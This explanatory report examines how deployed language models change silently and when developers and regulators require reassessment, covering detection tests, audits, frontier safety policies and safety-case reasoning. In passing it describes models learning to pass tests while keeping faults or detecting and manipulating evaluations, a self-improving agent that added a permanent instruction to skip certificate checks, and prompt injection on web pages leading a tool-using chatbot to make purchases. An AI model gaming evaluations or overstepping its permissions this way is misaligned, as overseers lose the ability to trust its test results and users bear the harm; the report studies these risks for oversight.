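The study found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most endpoints in the study served such models, but that doesn't fully explain the imbalance. If the closed models were those served by OpenAI, xAI and Azure, an open-weight endpoint had a suspected change about once a year and a closed one about once every four years. Although the published weights are fixed, a hosting company can store them at lower precision,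 change its software or serve another model under the same name.

Nobody confirmed the changes, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Two of the 37 changes also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, so the total may count some events twice.

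An alarm does not show which part of the system changed or whether the change matters for safety. In one case, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A company could also remove a filter that blocks questions about weapons without affecting the reply to "x", so an auditor who gets no alarm still has no evidence that the filters are the same.

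The test can also miss a change that affects only some requests. At its peak in 2025, an infrastructure fault at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging over all requests would reduce the measured effect of such a fault to about a sixth of its size in the affected requests. A company could also recognise the monitoring query and always return the old answer, although doing so would risk its reputation.

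A more basic problem is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid needing them by searching for short inputs at which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. Even at the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. If a small change to the model breaks the tie, the model gives the same token every time. The researchers sampled five such inputs three times each. If all five ties were still even, the chance of getting three identical answers from every input would be about 1 in 1,000.

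In daily checks over 23 days, this method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of the changes. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. But the researchers counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days, so they would have ignored one as brief as the 16 hours when Grok used old instructions.

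### Whether the behaviour changed too

An auditor has to repeat the original tests to find out whether a change matters. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four models in September 2025 to decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. Only the fourth, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still available.

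With identical prompts and 5,400 requests each time, GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities, but by 0.37 standard deviations instead of 0.47. An advantage for French names had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects indicated a real difference between the two years (*p* = 0.005), and a repeat five weeks later detected no further change. However, none of the nine effects passed the strictest test on its own, and the 2025 run did not record which model identifier the API returned. This is fairly good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weak evidence about any particular bias. Facchini does not claim to know the cause. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but after a year none of these four audits could be relied on to describe a model that was still available.

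Silent changes are more likely when a model is accessed through an alias, a name that the developer can point at updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an OpenAI alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also notes that neither that study nor other recent ones state how small a change they could have detected, which makes a finding of no change hard to interpret.

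### What companies let outsiders check

Auditors would have less to infer if companies said which version they were serving. For their August 2026 scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers and seven hosting services. The table shows some of the developers' results.

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
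| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to verify that the system served is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't connect these names, so an auditor can't tell which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to making this link, by stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Outsiders also can't confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the API match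 those in the report.

Chatbots are even harder to check. None of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of models over 19 months, with ten documented releases. A customer who kept the same code would have received a new model about every two months. DeepSeek announced these releases, so they were not silent updates, but a customer who didn't read the announcements could easily have assumed they were using one model the whole time.

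The hosting service Replicate labels each version of a model with a content hash, a code calculated from the version's files that changes if the files do. An auditor who records the hash can later ask for the same files, but must still trust Replicate to run them.

One author assigned all the scores, and the other checked whether the evidence supported them. Nobody scored the companies independently, so a small difference between totals, such as OpenAI's 23 points out of 37 and Anthropic's 20, may not be real. The finding that no developer allowed verification is more reliable, because a single counterexample would disprove it and Abraham and Bucknall searched for one. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company tests badly or misleads people.

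Contracts can also discourage independent checks. Cohere prohibits using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which a company might interpret to include benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall count all six companies' terms as restrictive, though Cohere's are much more clearly so. They propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

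### Three triggers and how to evade them

Abraham and Bucknall also propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers for when a change should create a duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
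| Behavioural drift | A large enough shift in behaviour across a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component change | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Disclose it in a log within a fixed time |

The formatting change in GPT-4 would probably have set off the proposal's drift trigger, because one of the suggested measures is whether a model still produces output in the required format. The company would have had to tell customers about the change, which broke their software, but would not have had to treat it as a new danger. GPT-4's change in refusals might have required a full evaluation even though it made the model safer. That seems reasonable, since nobody could know the change was an improvement without checking.

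A company could evade the first two triggers by training a model to behave steadily on the test prompts while it changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but accept that neither would remove the problem. A company could also split a large change into several small ones that each stay below the threshold. To prevent this form of bio-creep, the rule needs to compare each new version with a fixed one, such as the last version that had a full evaluation.

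The component trigger is harder to evade by training, because the company knows when it has edited a prompt. However, it also covers trivial changes. Even correcting a typo would require a log entry, and although each entry takes little effort, the important ones could get lost among hundreds of others. The list of components also leaves out the weights, so a company could retrain a model without telling anyone if the results stayed below both thresholds. Adding the weights to the list would close this gap.

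Outsiders can't see most components, so they would depend on the company to keep an honest log. The one-letter test would be most useful here. If it raised an alarm on a day with no log entry, a regulator could ask the company to explain, and the company would have to answer even if the cause was a harmless change of hardware.

### What a business can do itself

A business that builds a product on someone else's model can avoid some of these problems by pinning a snapshot and testing the next one before switching. Chishti and colleagues recommend writing down what the product needs from the model, grouping the tests by type of risk, and blocking any new version that fails in any group. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database programs must pass their tests, every structured reply must have the right format, and no program may fail a security test. Separate limits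 prevent an improvement in one group from hiding a failure in another.

Such limits are unreliable when there are few tests. Suppose a business runs 100 database tests and requires more than 95 passes. A good version with a long-run pass rate of 97% would miss that requirement 18% of the time, and a worse version with a rate of 93% would meet it 16% of the time. With 1,000 tests and the same 95% threshold, both error rates would be below 1%.

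The same problem affects the small trial by Chishti and colleagues, who ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, which they took as a sign of a silent change. But they also found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh set. It also suggests measuring how often two versions produce different outcomes for the same request, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, a new version refuses 15 that the old one answered and answers 15 that the old one refused. The refusal rate is unchanged, but 3% of outcomes differ, which gives the business 30 cases to inspect. This measure would miss an answer that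 changed from right to wrong, so the business also has to score the answers.

Tests should continue after the switch. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running them all the time, because ordinary monitoring for errors and delays won't reveal slightly worse answers. It also warns that changing the model and the prompt together carries the highest risk, and recommends testing each change separately before testing both together. A business could run the one-letter test every hour and its full set of tests after any alarm, but it would also need to run the full set on a schedule to catch changes that the one-letter test misses.

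Pinning a model version only postpones the decision. The providers that Facchini studied promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. In both cases the study could check, they gave less notice than promised. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers who had specified the older version got the newer one.

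Another host may keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. But moving to another host is itself an update, because the filters and other settings may differ. A business that can't accept these changes can run an open-weight model on its own computers and decide for itself when to replace it, though it then has to maintain the filters and security too.

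## When frontier developers must evaluate a changed model again

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have published rules for when to retest a model for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Governments have begun to add their own rules. Most of these rules are clearer about new models than about changes to existing ones.

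### Four times the compute, or six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was unusually exact about when a model had to be evaluated again. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. A model could meet this condition in two ways.

The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning that the new model did as well on tests as the old one would have done with four times the training compute. The gain counted even if it came entirely from better algorithms.

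The second was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of getting more out of a model. A footnote included better prompting and scaffolding, so changes outside the weights also counted. But Anthropic had no way to estimate their effect and measured only the time that had passed, so a tool that doubled what a model could do counted no more than a trivial one added on the same day.

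The policy required no further testing of a model that was below both limits, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order an assessment.

Comparing each release with the last assessed model protected against bio-creep. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. A rule that compared neighbouring releases would never require an assessment. But the third release after the last assessed model has 3.4 times that model's effective compute, and the fourth has 5.1 times, so the fourth would trigger an assessment.

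Anthropic originally set the interval at three months. It finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their methods, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Under version 2.2, testing and the resulting decision were ideally to take about a month. A change made just after one assessment could therefore go about seven months before Anthropic reached a decision on a model that included it.

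### Anthropic's move to scheduled reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has no fourfold trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication, as well as some models that only its staff use.

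Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model when it publicly releases one that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish such an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage, or of automating research, than any model it has analysed.

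The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly", and Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen. But a Risk Report covers much more than the old trigger measured. It has to describe safeguards as well as abilities, and Anthropic promises either to keep those safeguards or to report noteworthy changes to them, generally in the next report.

If Anthropic weakens a filter the day after one report's coverage date, the change might still not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic allows the gap of up to 30 days because it wants these reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, which is difficult if staff must add very recent changes at short notice.

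The policy also keeps changing. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and two revised the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic described the first revision mostly as clarification. Even so, anyone comparing a finding from March with one from July has to check whether the same definition of the threshold applied to both.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, called for evaluations at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* put more weight on evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the policy again.

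OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more detailed triggers. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will carry out a new risk assessment and update the model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. A new tool could therefore count if it materially increases risk. The examples don't mention system prompts, but a change to one could also count if it undermined OpenAI's basis for accepting the risks.

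OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- OpenAI considers the model "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice.

The first exception could let a change in behaviour go unevaluated. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o became more flattering without becoming notably more capable, so a similar change would not by itself rule out that exception. The second depends on a plan that can be delayed, and the old model may stay in service long after the new one arrives.

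Under its framework, OpenAI "may" also run "lighter-touch" evaluations from time to time, for instance when it releases an updated model. These could be a sensible first check on small updates, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to running them.

Sometimes a company needs to reassess a model because the evidence has changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) explains that the company first thought its model Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability and, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, concluded that it had. The governance framework allows for this by treating the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. A rule that required reassessment only after updates would have left the first estimate in place.

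Google DeepMind's framework has a different kind of rule, quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans 2025 Edition* (2025), which requires corporate safety councils to review the company's response when a model reaches an "alert threshold". Because a test result triggers the review, it happens only if someone has already decided to test the changed model.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet them, and OpenAI's triggers follow it closely. The Code also treats a material change in a model's "affordances", which include the tools it can use, as a reason to update the model's report. When the reason for an update is a company's own deliberate change, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. These duties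 are separate from the rules for high-risk systems, which exempt some changes that a provider planned in advance.

The European Commission has also published a compute threshold, but its purpose is to help determine whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this applies mainly to fine-tuning. Writing a prompt or connecting a tool uses no training compute, so a company could add any number of prompts or tools without reaching the threshold.

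California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define substantial modification, but it requires the largest developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts. OpenAI uses its governance framework to do this, but the section on model reports ties the main trigger for updating a report to the EU law and gives no separate test for California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely, so the same question of what counts as substantial modification will arise there.

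| Rule | Date | What sets off a new assessment or report | Review regardless of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 to February 2026 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | In effect, every six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | From 8 July 2026 | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | Risk Report every three to six months |
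| OpenAI's governance framework | Published 28 May 2026 | The basis for accepting the risks is materially undermined | A decision every six months, with three exceptions |
| EU Code of Practice | Duties apply from August 2025 | The same, including through a material change in tools | Every six months, with similar exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Yearly review of the developer's framework |

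### One new tool and the same weights

Suppose a developer fully assessed a chatbot two months ago. Without changing the weights, the developer now gives the chatbot a tool that can log in to websites, fill in forms and place orders, and rewrites the system prompt so that the chatbot completes tasks instead of explaining how to do them.

When the model misunderstands a request, the new version takes a wrong action, whereas the old version gave a wrong answer that the user could ignore. If it misunderstands one request in 1,000 and handles 200,000 tasks a day, that would be 200 wrong orders, messages or forms every day, even though its error rate on the old tests has not changed. Criminals could also exploit the new tool by hiding an instruction on a web page that leads the model to make a purchase.

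| Rule | Would it require a fresh evaluation? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not for another four months, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered one |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Probably not at once; the next Risk Report would cover the model |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Yes, if OpenAI judged that the tool materially increased risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, and before release, if the tool materially undermined the case for accepting the risks |
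| Commission's compute threshold | No, because the update used no training compute |
| California's SB 53 | A new report, but only if the developer considered the model substantially modified |

Version 3.4 is hard to apply to an old model with a powerful new tool because its trigger is the public deployment of a more capable *model*. Anthropic could reasonably count the combination as a more capable model, but the policy doesn't require it to.

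None of these rules is certain to require an immediate evaluation. The two most likely to require one use the word "materially", and the developer is the first to judge what is material. Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, the company would at least have to log the new prompt and tool.

A provision in OpenAI's framework could remove much of the discretion over when to reassess a model. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its justification along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification may no longer hold. For this chatbot, one condition could be that the model becomes able to act on websites. OpenAI would then need to reassess the model when it added the new tool, without debating whether the change was material. As with a stopping boundary in a trial, the company chooses the condition in advance, before it has a finished product waiting for release.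 This works less well for changes to prompts, since nobody can list every sentence that might matter.

### Relying on a similar earlier model

The "similarly safe or safer" exception lets a company carry over an earlier assessment. Under the Code, the company compares the changed model with a reference model, generally one that has already had a full assessment with acceptable results. The changed model should score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks of dangerous ability, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no difference between the two that could foreseeably increase the risk.

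The second condition would probably exclude the chatbot with the new tool. Without that condition, the chatbot could easily qualify, because its scores on a written biology test would not change.

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of similarity when the test is small. Suppose a company asks the old and new models the same 100 questions and they get different results on 20 of them. A new model whose true score is 5 points higher would still have about a 16% chance of scoring no higher on this test. An equally able model would score higher about 46% of the time by luck. The size of the "negligible" margin therefore strongly affects which models qualify, and a company should set it before seeing the scores.

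Anthropic allows a looser kind of reliance. It expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports, "with appropriate justification" for each grouping. This avoids repetition and is reasonable for, say, a model and a slightly faster copy. But the policy doesn't set a test for similarity, so readers have to judge each justification themselves.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also relies on other versions, since some of its figures are the highest from several internal snapshots. Anthropic's 2025 policy gives the reason for including snapshots without safeguards. Someone might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, so testers should remove any safety training that could hide what a model can do.

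Reporting the highest score is cautious when the claim is about a model's ability. Suppose three snapshots score 40, 46 and 43 on a test where 60 would be alarming, and the company releases the third. Reporting 46 overstates the released model's ability. But 46 is a poor baseline for the next update, because a successor that scored 45 would seem to have lost ability when it had gained 2 points over the model in use. For the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, the cautious choice would be to report the lowest figure, because the highest would make the model look safer than it is.

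Anthropic has also used one fixed model as a reference point. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A claim that the next model is "similar" to the last is just as uncertain when it relies on the same kind of measurement.

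### A safety case for a model still in training

A model in training changes at every step. Developers can test saved copies of its weights, called checkpoints, but by the time they have the results, training has already changed the model further. Safety evidence therefore goes out of date much faster during training than after release.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training runs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a process in which a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and developers need evidence of aligned behaviour (roughly, that the model does what they intend) throughout training. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When its staff start using a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.

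Evidence about the sandbox can last longer than evidence about the model. Training the model doesn't change the sandbox, so if engineers show that the sandbox blocks all connections to the internet, their finding holds until the model becomes able to find a way out that they did not test. But training may change the model's behaviour, so an earlier finding that it behaved honestly may no longer hold.

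A safety case for a training run therefore has to include the claim that the model will not change enough between tests to make the last result misleading. Developers could support this claim with records of how quickly similar abilities and behaviours changed in earlier runs. This support is weakest when a run is much larger than any before it, which is also when the safety case matters most.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a simple rule for dangerous abilities. The company would compare a model in early training with a model that needed stronger security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until it had that security. The rule was practical because the reference model stayed fixed and the comparison used effective compute, a scale with no equivalent for honesty or obedience.

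Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 200 checkpoints and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a problem. The chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. If the developer pauses only when an independent second test confirms the first, the chance of an unnecessary pause falls to about 2%. But if each test detects a real problem 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so the problem is more likely to persist until the next checkpoint. While the second test is running, the developer could tighten the sandbox, which costs much less than ending the run.

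If developers adjust the training until a model passes a test it had failed, the model may learn to pass that test while keeping the fault. The same can happen with medical software when a company tests each new version on the same patients. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A safety case would be stronger if it included some tests whose results never influenced the training.

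### Why developers want fewer triggers and critics want more

Developers have good reasons not to repeat a full assessment at every change. Claude Code had 38 releases in 46 days in the spring of 2026. If each had needed the month of testing that Anthropic once allowed for a comprehensive assessment, the company would have had dozens running at once. Monitoring also requires substantial computing. Constantin put the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

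A strict rule can also delay repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within days of releasing the sycophantic version, and Anthropic needed to fix the flaw in Claude Code that let a disguised command run without permission. A month's wait would have left users with the faulty versions. This is a reason to exempt urgent fixes and evaluate them soon afterwards, but not to release a powerful new tool untested.

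Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval is the best evidence that evaluating more often can make evaluations worse. The company judged that its teams were putting too much effort into meeting the schedule and too little into improving their methods. This is a self-assessment, but it is more credible because Anthropic also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

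Critics worry about abilities that appear between evaluations. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability might appear over a threefold increase or less, so the post argues for OpenAI's original rule of testing at every doubling of compute over Anthropic's fourfold interval.

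If an ability emerges steadily over a fivefold increase in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, a company that tests just before it begins to emerge and again after a fourfold increase will find it 86% complete. If the company tested again after a doubling instead, it would find the ability 43% complete. Testing at every doubling would require four rounds of evaluations over a sixteenfold increase in compute, instead of two.

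Neither company's current documents contain an interval that outsiders could check. Anthropic replaced its number with "significantly more capable", and OpenAI's governance framework refers to material changes. Effective compute was an imperfect measure and would have missed the invented tool update. But a company would have had to explain why it exceeded a published limit, and it is hard to contradict a company that calls its own update insignificant. A numerical limit would be a useful backstop alongside a written list of changes that always require a new evaluation, such as giving a model a new way to act in the world.

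Outside review does not yet fill this gap. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the choice of reviewers, can also require a review, but that review can be private. Anthropic will also commission an outside check about once a year, but the check will cover only whether it followed its procedures. That reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had decided an update was not significant without having to assess whether the decision was right.

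## Deciding what an update resets

Frontier developers mostly judge for themselves whether an update is significant. A better rule would let anyone with the facts work out which evidence still counts after an update and which the developer has to collect again. There are four serious candidates for such a rule.

### Four possible rules

The strictest rule is to restart the whole safety record at each update. This way, nobody has to predict what an update will affect, and such predictions have often been wrong. After Waymo's engineers changed how its cars predict traffic, the cars began to drive past school buses. A change that Anthropic meant to delete some old text only once made Claude Code forgetful. A full restart also prevents a company from keeping old evidence by arguing that its own change was minor. But the record for a product like Claude Code would restart nearly every day, leaving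 too little time to gather enough evidence to rule out a rare harm.

A company could instead keep all its evidence until harm appears. Most updates are harmless, so a long record usually describes the new version fairly well, and common faults show up quickly in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this reasoning, in which a company infers that an updated language model is safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on safety benchmarks. But someone has to be looking for the right harm, and OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

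Under a plan approved in advance, a company keeps whatever evidence the plan allows and runs tests it chose before it had a finished product to release. This worked for Fibresolve, which performs one task, but it suits a general-purpose assistant less well.

The remaining option is to divide the safety record into separate claims, list what each depends on, and reopen only those that depend on something the update changed. This keeps more evidence than a full restart and can cover changes that nobody planned. If the list is wrong, though, the company will keep evidence it should have discarded. This is still the best of the four options for software that changes every week, and the company can combine it with the others. A change plan can supply the tests for claims the company often reopens, and a full restart is the right response when nobody knows what changed.

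### Reopening one claim at a time

Reynolds gives an invented example of an Ontario law firm whose lawyers review research memos drafted by an AI product. The firm tests one fixed configuration, including the model, legal database, prompt and review instructions, on 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employer must give. It will use the product for a kind of request only if it can show, among other things, that fewer than 3% of the final memos for that kind have a serious defect. The product passes on termination clauses, where one of the 200 memos has a serious defect and the upper confidence limit on the defect rate is 2.35%. It fails on notice, where 18 memos have one. The claim that a later model would also pass is "unresolved" because the firm has not tested one.

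According to Reynolds, if the firm then gets a new model, it can keep its definition of a defect, its rule for which requests count, its scoring procedure and the lists of legal authorities its lawyers prepared. But it needs new evidence about the memos, because the model writes them.

Evidence about the parts that stay the same needs more care. The old model's drafts were defective for 38 of the 200 termination requests, and only one memo was still defective after review. Suppose the new model produces only 20 defective drafts out of 200, but its typical mistake is leaving out an important case, which reviewers notice half the time. Ten of the 200 memos, or 5%, would then be defective after review. That exceeds the 3% limit, even though the drafts have improved and the lawyers and their instructions are the same. The firm therefore has to reopen its claim about human review whenever an update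 might change the kind of mistake the model makes.

A safety case makes these dependencies easier to see, because it links each claim to the argument and evidence for it. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The company supports this claim with a formal procedure for making and reversing changes, a comparison with the previous version, safety measurements that stay within limits set in advance, and a record that someone approved the revised case.

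The comparison is the weak part because it requires "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks, which is easier to achieve with a small test than with a large one. A company that ran 200 tests on each version would miss a rise in failures from 5% to 8% about two times in three. Another of Lee and colleagues' patterns, for systems whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong, uses a non-inferiority margin. A company should use one for updates too, requiring evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one by more than a set amount.

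They applied that second pattern to a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a person paired with GPT-4o and 3.0% for two people, against a limit of 5%. If the agency moved to a newer model, it could keep the 200 bids, the scoring rules, the rate for two people and the 5% limit, and would only have to remeasure the rate for a person paired with the model.

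The table applies the same reasoning to a chatbot.

| Evidence | Retrained weights | New system prompt | New tool | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task definitions | Keep | Keep | Keep, and add tasks that use the tool | Keep |
| Scoring methods | Keep, but check any automated grader against people | Keep | Keep, and add a way to score actions | Keep |
| Capability tests | Repeat | Repeat those that included the old prompt | Repeat with the tool | Keep those run without the filter |
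| Refusal tests | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat, and add requests to act | Repeat |
| Incident rates | Restart the count | Restart the count | Restart for tasks that could use the tool | Restart for harms the filter was meant to block |

A new tool usually comes with new instructions, and then the prompt column applies too. When several changes arrive together, the company should follow the strictest entry in each row and test the changes in combination. If a model's provider won't say what it changed, or won't let customers keep the old model, Reynolds recommends narrower or conditional approval.

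Some updates change the process that makes or tests later updates, and these reopen many more safety claims. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of making improvements. Some test tasks involved websites whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for, and the improving agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. In a case like this, a company has to reopen every claim that relied on the faulty process, including claims about versions it has already approved. It can't just repeat the tests with the same scoring methods.

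### When two versions behave almost alike

The evidence in the last row of the table takes the longest to replace, because a new count of rare incidents can take months. A company will want to avoid repeating the count by showing that the new version is very similar to the old one.

Average scores are a poor way to show how much a system's behaviour has changed between versions. Reynolds cites a study in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, scores on individual questions moved by 6.8 percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the average score moved by only 0.7 points. A better test is to give both versions the same requests and count how often their behaviour differs.

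Suppose the two versions would differ in a harm-relevant way on a share *D* of requests. Let *h* be the share on which both cause harm, *b* the share on which only the new version does, and *c* the share on which only the old version does. The old version's harm rate is *h* + *c* and the new version's is *h* + *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives

new rate − old rate = *b* − *c*.

Both *b* and *c* are part of *D*, so neither can be larger than *D*. The two harm rates can therefore differ by at most *D*. This holds for any kind of update, as long as the requests are like those the new version will get from its users.

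The bound is almost useless for rare harms. Suppose monitoring has shown that the old version harms at most 1 request in 10,000, and *D* is 2%. The new version's rate could then be as high as 0.01% + 2% = 2.01%, about 200 times the old limit, because every disagreement could be a new harm. To rule out more than a doubling, *D* must be at most 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the company would have to run about 30,000 requests without a disagreement to show that. Few language models would pass this test even without an update. When Chen and colleagues ran the same snapshot of GPT-3.5 twice, up to 7% of its survey answers changed.

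The method becomes much stronger when people inspect the disagreements. Suppose the company runs 100,000 requests through both versions and finds 2,000 disagreements. Reviewers read all 2,000 and find none in which only the new version causes harm. By the rule of three, such new harms occur in at most 3 requests in 100,000. Adding this to the old limit gives 1.3 in 10,000 for the new version. Confidence in the combined limit is at least 90% instead of 95%, because either limit could be wrong. Reading all 100,000 pairs of replies would have given the same result, so reading only the disagreements cuts the work by 98%.

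This saving depends on a program that recognises every difference that matters. The disagreement measure in *RADE* compares only the type of outcome. If both versions answered a medical question but only the new one recommended a fatal dose, nobody would read the new reply. A program that compared the wording would catch this, but it would also flag almost every pair of chatbot replies. Automated judges can reduce the work, but *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a finding that correcting a judge's scores with human labels at most halves the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging.

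### Provable limits on changes to the weights

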